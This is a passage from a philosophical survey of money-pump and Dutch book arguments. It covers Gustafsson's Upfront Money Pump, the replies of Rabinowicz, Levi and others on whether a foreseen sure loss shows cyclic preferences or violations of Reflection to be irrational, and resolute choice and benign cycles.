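Every recommended choice is an acceptance, so the problem is BI-terminating. Gustafsson uses this to show that the agent must accept the first offer, without assuming anything about what she would do after choosing irrationally. Suppose she could reach the third offer without choosing irrationally. She would then still be rational there and would accept y. Knowing this at the second offer, she should have taken z, which she prefers to y. So she can't reach the third offer without choosing irrationally.

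Suppose next that she could reach the second offer without choosing irrationally. She would accept z there, since refusing it would be irrational. But then she should have taken x−ε at the first offer, because she prefers it to z. So refusing the first offer is irrational.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also show how to take a million dollars from her with a single trade. The exploiter first offers to let her keep x for $1,000,000.02. If she refuses, he offers z for a cent less, then y for another cent less, then x again, and so on down to y for one cent. If she refuses every offer, she keeps x for nothing. By backward induction, she should accept the first offer, as long as a one-cent difference never reverses her preference between neighbouring boxes, however much they cost. Few people's preferences would meet this condition for Christmas ornaments at a million dollars, but Gustafsson's argument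 against cyclic preferences requires only a small loss.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that we can defend Skyrms's Dutch book on similarly weak assumptions, although it isn't BI-terminating. Suppose it were rational for his agent to refuse today's bets. She would then still be rational tomorrow and would sell the bet on A if E were true, so refusing has an expected value of −1 + 0.2ε. Buying both bets has an expected value of −1 + 2.2ε if she would sell tomorrow and 2ε if she wouldn't. Buying is therefore better in either case, so refusing can't be rational, even if she has no idea what she would do after buying.

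The same reasoning fails for the pump with repeated offers. If refusing the first offer were rational, the agent would end up with z−2ε. Trading might lead to x−3ε, which she prefers to z−2ε, or to y−ε, which she doesn't.

### Ways out of the Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson considers an agent who prefers x−ε to z but thinks it worse to have x−ε when she could have kept x. If she prefers z to having x−ε in that case, she can refuse the first offer. He replies that if we could always distinguish outcomes this finely, we could make any series of choices look rational. He would count two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them, and he argues that it requires indifference here.

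The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a different defence in 2017, which he calls self-regulation. An agent who follows it avoids, if she can, any option that might lead to an outcome she would not choose if she could pick freely among all the possible outcomes. She would not pick x−ε when x, y and z are also available, so she refuses the first offer.

Gustafsson objects that this doesn't answer the argument that refusing is irrational. At the first offer, the agent can still predict that refusing will get her z, which she likes less than x−ε. Ahmed responds that even if she is irrational, she avoids exploitation. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant, because he wants to know whether her preferences are rational. Self-regulation protects her from the Upfront Money Pump, since after refusing the first offer she ends up with x, y or z and pays nothing. But Gustafsson describes a more complicated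 scheme in which an agent who follows self-regulation still pays for something she could have kept for free.

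## Does a foreseen sure loss show irrationality?

An agent with cyclic preferences pays three dollars to end up with the box she already owned, and an agent who violates Reflection loses a dollar, even though both know the whole schedule of offers in advance. In 2000, Rabinowicz argued that these losses don't prove either agent irrational.

He starts from the idea that we can assess a belief or preference in two ways. We can ask how well someone does by acting on it, and we can ask whether she has good grounds for it. Pragmatic arguments look only at how well she does. That would be enough if nothing but usefulness could justify an attitude, but he finds such a view too extreme. His argument then goes like this:

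1. An agent can have good grounds for violating Reflection, as the investigator who expects to be brainwashed does.
2. An exploiter can still make her lose money for certain, even if she has foresight.
3. So the fact that an exploiter can do this to someone doesn't by itself prove her irrational.
4. So it doesn't prove that an agent with cyclic preferences is irrational either.

The conclusion is limited. Cyclic preferences may still be irrational, but their critics need some other way to show it.

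One could accept the first three steps and resist the fourth, and Rabinowicz credits Magnus Jiborn and Edward McClennen with raising this objection. The investigator loses money because she expects her judgement to get worse, whereas the agent with cyclic preferences expects her preferences not to change. Her loss can't be explained by a future decline, so the fault may lie in the preferences themselves.

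### The married couple

Rabinowicz answers with an example adapted from David Christensen. A husband and wife share their money, and each can spend it without asking the other. The wife thinks her husband is too sceptical about A, so she gives A a probability of 3/4 conditional on his giving it 1/2. The exploiter sells her the two bets that the investigator bought and, if the husband gives A a probability of 1/2, buys the third bet from him for $10. The couple lose a dollar whatever happens. Neither spouse is irrational, but they disagree and are spending the same money. Donald Gillies proved that an exploiter can make a Dutch book against any group of this kind unless all its members have the same probabilities.

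Rabinowicz thinks a money pump would also work on the couple. Suppose the wife prefers y to x and x to z, while the husband prefers z to y. Neither has cyclic preferences. The wife trades x for y, the husband trades y for z, and the wife trades z for x, with a small payment each time. He adds that such losses can happen even if both spouses fully understand what is going on. That is wrong for these three trades if a refusal ends the offers, because foresight then protects the wife just as it protects the agent in the standard pump.

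The example works if we use the Upfront Money Pump instead:

| Offer | Who decides | Outcome of refusing | Outcome of accepting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third (y) | wife | x | y | accept |
| Second (z) | husband | y, because his wife would accept the third offer | z | accept |
| First (x−ε) | wife | z, because her husband would accept the second offer | x−ε | accept |

The couple now pay a dollar to keep their own box, although both have foresight.

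We might wish the couple coordinated better, but we wouldn't call the wife irrational for being unable to control her husband. Rabinowicz thinks the case of one person at different times is essentially the same. At each offer, the person does what is best by her present beliefs and preferences, and she may be unable to control what she does later.

Gustafsson rejects Brian Hedden's similar comparison between one person at different times and the players in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two people each do what is best for themselves and end up with a result that both like less than one they could have reached together. This happens only because they want different things. An agent with cyclic preferences wants the same things throughout and remembers what she has already chosen, so we would expect her to be able to coordinate with herself.

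This is a serious objection to Rabinowicz's use of the couple. The couple is a good model of the investigator, who will disagree tomorrow with what she thinks today, but a poorer model of the agent with cyclic preferences, who loses money even though she never disagrees with her earlier self.

### Sticking to a plan

A resolute chooser escapes both schemes because she sticks to a plan whose outcome she finds worth choosing. By today's probabilities, the investigator's best plan is to buy today's two bets, collect the premiums and refuse to sell tomorrow. In the pump with repeated offers, the resolute chooser won't aim for x−3ε when she could have x. If she aims for z−2ε, she trades twice and then refuses to trade again.

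But she preferred x−3ε to z−2ε when she made this plan, so she seems to have a reason to trade a third time. As Rabinowicz reads McClennen's 1990 book, she refuses because adopting the plan changes her preferences, and by the time the third offer arrives she would rather keep z.

Rabinowicz agrees that this sort of self-control is good to have. People have it in varying degrees, usually more over an hour than over a year. But he denies that rationality requires it. What an agent should do now depends on her current beliefs and values, including her beliefs about whether she will keep to a plan. If she knows she won't, she can rationally take that into account.

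He had already proposed a compromise in 1995, which he calls wise choice. A wise chooser considers only the plans that she expects to carry out if she adopts them. If she trusts herself to go on refusing trades, she can plan to keep x. If she knows she would give in at the second and third offers, she can decide only about the first, and she ends up paying three dollars like the sophisticated chooser. Unlike a sophisticated chooser, she allows that adopting a plan may affect her later choices, and she needn't expect those choices to be rational.

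Gustafsson doesn't think that resoluteness can rescue cyclic preferences at all. He goes through six accounts of how an agent might stick to her plan and objects to each:

| Why she sticks to her plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| She follows it even though she prefers to deviate | It is irrational to choose against her own overall preference |
| Adopting it changes her preferences | If she must give up her cyclic preferences to avoid the loss, the argument against them has succeeded |
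| Adopting it makes her unable to deviate | She still seems able to deviate. If she isn't, she had an extra option at the start that the original problem doesn't include |
| She has a second-order preference for being steadfast | Her overall preferences should already take this into account |
| She cares whether she has broken a plan or paid for something she could have kept | An old plan or a lost opportunity gives her no reason to choose differently now |
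| She follows it unless she prefers to deviate | In the Upfront Money Pump she does prefer to deviate |

Gustafsson's objection about changed preferences applies directly to the account that Rabinowicz finds in McClennen. Rabinowicz considered whether choosing a plan is just an extra option at the start. He thought not, because a resolute agent still has to decide again at every step. But then she needs a reason to refuse a trade that she prefers to make, and Gustafsson thinks she has none.

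### Why Gustafsson thinks the loss is proof

Gustafsson's own argument relies on two principles. Under the Principle of Unexploitability, it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. Under the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, if some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to violate a requirement of rationality, those preferences are irrational in every situation. He defends the second principle on the grounds that rationality shouldn't depend on luck, so two people with the same cyclic preferences are equally irrational even if only one of them meets an exploiter. The rarity of money pumps is therefore no objection to his argument, and neither is the fact that cyclic preferences sometimes benefit people.

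The investigator looks like a counterexample to the Principle of Unexploitability. She knowingly ends up a dollar poorer, although she could have kept the dollar by refusing every bet. Gustafsson assumes that an agent's preferences stay fixed throughout his decision problems. The investigator's preferences between bets change overnight, so his principle as worded covers her even though his arguments don't. He could restrict the principle to agents whose preferences don't change, and it would still count against cyclic preferences, but he would have to give up the general claim that a foreseen sure loss shows irrationality.

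Johanna Thoma objected in 2020 that money-pump arguments can rely on two different standards. An agent meets the first if she does what is best, at each moment, among the outcomes still open to her, and the second if she does well by her preferences among everything that was open at the start. Some agents can't meet both. Gustafsson replies that both standards are plausible, and that an agent whose preferences force her to violate one of them is irrational. But Rabinowicz held in 2000 that rationality in action is a local requirement, which fits only the moment-by-moment standard.

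### Levi's tax

Levi also judges the agent by the options she has when she chooses. In the passages of his 2002 article that Rabinowicz quotes, Levi argues that synchronic and diachronic schemes differ in this respect. An agent who accepts every bet in a synchronic Dutch book could have refused them all and been better off whatever happened. Something is wrong with her because she took a dominated option.

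In a diachronic scheme, the agent can only accept or refuse the offer in front of her. She can predict her later choices but can't make them yet. Refusing everything would take several choices at different times, so she never has that option. Levi concludes that she never chooses a dominated option and so can't be called irrational on that ground. Rabinowicz notes that Teddy Seidenfeld makes the same point.

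Levi accepts that the pump costs the agent money, and compares the loss to a tax on her preferences. She could avoid the tax by changing them, but he likens this to deciding that grapes are sour because you can't reach them. Changing them may sometimes be a good idea, but he doesn't think rationality demands it. He responds similarly to Skyrms's Dutch book. The agent can only buy the conditional bet or refuse it, and refusing doesn't dominate buying, so he sees nothing wrong with buying it.

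Gustafsson discusses an objection of this kind and agrees that the agent's first choice seems rational given her preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves. In the Upfront Money Pump, she can secure x−ε by paying, but she can't secure x, because her cyclic preferences would lead her to trade it away later. Levi could accept all of this and still call the dollar a tax. They disagree about whether preferences that prevent an agent from keeping what she has are defective or merely cost her money.

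### Choosing from the whole cycle

Levi rejects cyclic preferences for a simpler reason, which doesn't involve an exploiter. Suppose the agent may choose freely among x, y and z. Whichever one she considers, she prefers another, so none of the three is acceptable. Rabinowicz quotes Levi as finding this argument convincing and the pump with repeated offers "far less compelling".

Rabinowicz replies that the preferences in the cycle are about choices between two options and don't settle what to choose from three. He calls a cycle benign if at least one option is worth choosing when all of them are available, and vicious if none is. A resolute chooser can escape the pump only if her cycle is benign, since otherwise she has no outcome to aim for.

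Rabinowicz illustrates a benign cycle with a lawn that people cross to save time. One more crossing never does visible damage, so allowing one more always seems better. But after enough crossings, the lawn looks so bad that allowing none would have been better. If that happens at the hundredth crossing, we might sensibly choose ninety-nine, even though we would still prefer a hundred in a straight choice between the two.

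Yair Levy (2014) defends a similar view in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*. He uses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering and staying at home to Rome. But Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would then seem cowardly. If he can choose among all three, he may be quite happy with Rome, which seems cultured. Levy thinks preferences between pairs needn't determine a choice from all three. One might reply that Maurice has no real cycle, because staying at home to avoid the mountains is a different option from staying at home instead of visiting Rome. Levy thinks his point holds even where no such distinction is available. He doesn't conclude that cyclic preferences are rational.

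Gustafsson describes a rule, due to Thomas Schwartz, that makes such choices possible. It rejects an option A only if some other available option B is preferred both to A and to everything that A is preferred to. Given x, y, z and x−ε, the rule permits x, y or z but rejects x−ε, because x is preferred both to x−ε and to z, the only option that x−ε is preferred to.

Levi's argument doesn't refute every cycle, but anyone who defends a benign one has to give up the natural principle that if an option is worth choosing, so is any available option that you prefer to it. Rabinowicz pointed out in 2014 that this principle can't hold for a benign cycle in the pump. If it did, we could start from any acceptable outcome and go round the cycle until even x−3ε was acceptable. He admits that his approach may seem extremely permissive.

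### Deciding on one offer at a time

In 2006, Rabinowicz conceded Levi's point about the agent's options. He had wanted her loss to be unavoidable, so he had assumed that she couldn't control her later choices. In response, he changed the example so that she could decide on the whole series at the start, and would carry out her decision, but in fact takes each offer as it comes. Refusing every offer is now available to her in the same sense as in a synchronic Dutch book, where she could decide on all the bets together but doesn't.

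In both cases the exploiter depends on disunified decision-making, in which the agent decides on each offer separately. Rabinowicz therefore thinks that both kinds of pragmatic argument support only conditional advice, for people who decide this way. Doing so may be sensible, because considering every combination takes effort and people can't always bind themselves in advance.

A Dutch book can consist of a single bet. An agent who gives "it will rain or it won't" a probability of 0.9 will sell a $1 bet on it for 90 cents and is certain to lose 10 cents. Rabinowicz answers that she would do this only if she failed to recognize a logical truth or didn't mind losing money, so his claim still holds for people who can do logic and want to be better off.

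David Lewis gave a different diagnosis in a passage that Levy quotes. He thought that an agent vulnerable to a Dutch book has "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction", and that this is irrational whether or not anyone exploits it. Skyrms once made a similar suggestion about synchronic Dutch books. Rabinowicz replies that someone can like each bet and dislike the package without contradicting herself, because the value of a whole need not be the sum of the values of its parts. For example, a knife is more useful than a fork, but a knife and fork are more useful than two knives. The comparison is not very persuasive for small bets, since a dollar won on one bet is worth as much as a dollar won on another.

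In his 2006 rejoinder, as Rabinowicz quotes it, Levi argues that an agent is already irrational if she can choose among all eight paths through the pump with repeated offers but considers only whether to make the next trade. On his view, this holds whether or not the options she ignores are better than the one she takes, and whether the offers come together or one after another. If he is right, we can learn nothing about her preferences from her loss, because the fault is in how she decides. Synchronic Dutch books would then fail too, although Levi had accepted them in 2002.

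Rabinowicz thinks that this demands too much, because nobody considers every available option. Someone deciding whether to accept a dinner invitation doesn't usually compare every way of spending the next month. He suggests two weaker requirements:

- The options she considers must cover every possibility, so that she is bound to take one of them.
- If she considers an option that some available option dominates, she must also consider at least one option that dominates it.

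The agent in the pump meets both. She considers accepting the next trade and refusing it, which covers every possibility. Refusing all three trades dominates accepting all three, but she considers neither plan. And refusing all three doesn't dominate accepting just the next one, which might leave her with y−ε.

This reply is correct, but an agent can satisfy the second requirement by keeping her options narrow. The agent in the pump also has foresight, so she knows that deciding on one trade at a time will cost her three dollars. If she could decide on all three just as easily, it is hard to see why she shouldn't. Rabinowicz's defence is more convincing when making or keeping such a decision is difficult. But that case relies on the limited self-control he had assumed in 2000, so it again faces Levi's original objection that refusing everything isn't an option.

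### Which arguments are stronger

Rabinowicz ended his 2000 paper with a dilemma. Accepting a synchronic Dutch book would prove that something was deeply wrong with a person, because we expect a rational person to control the decisions she makes at one time, but anyone with a little logical insight would refuse it. Diachronic schemes can work on sensible people, but that doesn't prove those people irrational.

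By 2006, Rabinowicz no longer thought that either synchronic or diachronic Dutch book arguments could prove that a given rule is a requirement of rationality, though he considered the diachronic ones somewhat stronger as practical advice. In 2014, he went further and called synchronic Dutch books "considerably less compelling". Deciding separately over time, he writes, is "a fact of life", whereas simultaneous offers are easy to decide on together, so we have less need of rules that protect us when we don't. An agent who decides on simultaneous offers separately must also ignore what she is doing about the others at that moment.

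He illustrates the difference with an example from Adam Elga. An agent's probability for a coin landing heads is a range from 0.2 to 0.8 rather than a single number, and she judges each choice by the lowest expected value that range allows. She can buy a bet on heads and a bet on tails, each costing $10 and paying $25 if it wins. Together they guarantee a gain of $5, but the lowest expected value of either one alone is 0.2 × $25 − $10 = −$5.

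If the bets come one after the other, she foresees that once she has bought the first, buying the second will guarantee the gain. So she buys both, as Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich pointed out. If the bets come together, she refuses both and misses the gain only if she considers each as though the other weren't on offer.

Rabinowicz shares Levi's view that it is unreasonable to avoid the tax no matter what, especially when a rule isn't compelling in itself. Reflection is his example of such a rule. In 2006, he contrasted it with the laws of probability and with transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers y to x and z to y to prefer z to x. He thought these laws and transitivity had a strong claim to be requirements of rationality, though pragmatic arguments couldn't establish that they were.

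Rabinowicz gives no separate verdict on conditionalization in his 2000, 2006 and 2014 papers. In the two later papers he groups it with Reflection as one of the "more controversial" principles. But his objection to Reflection doesn't automatically apply to conditionalization. Someone who expects to be brainwashed has good reason to distrust her future probabilities, but this gives her no reason to plan to respond badly to evidence.
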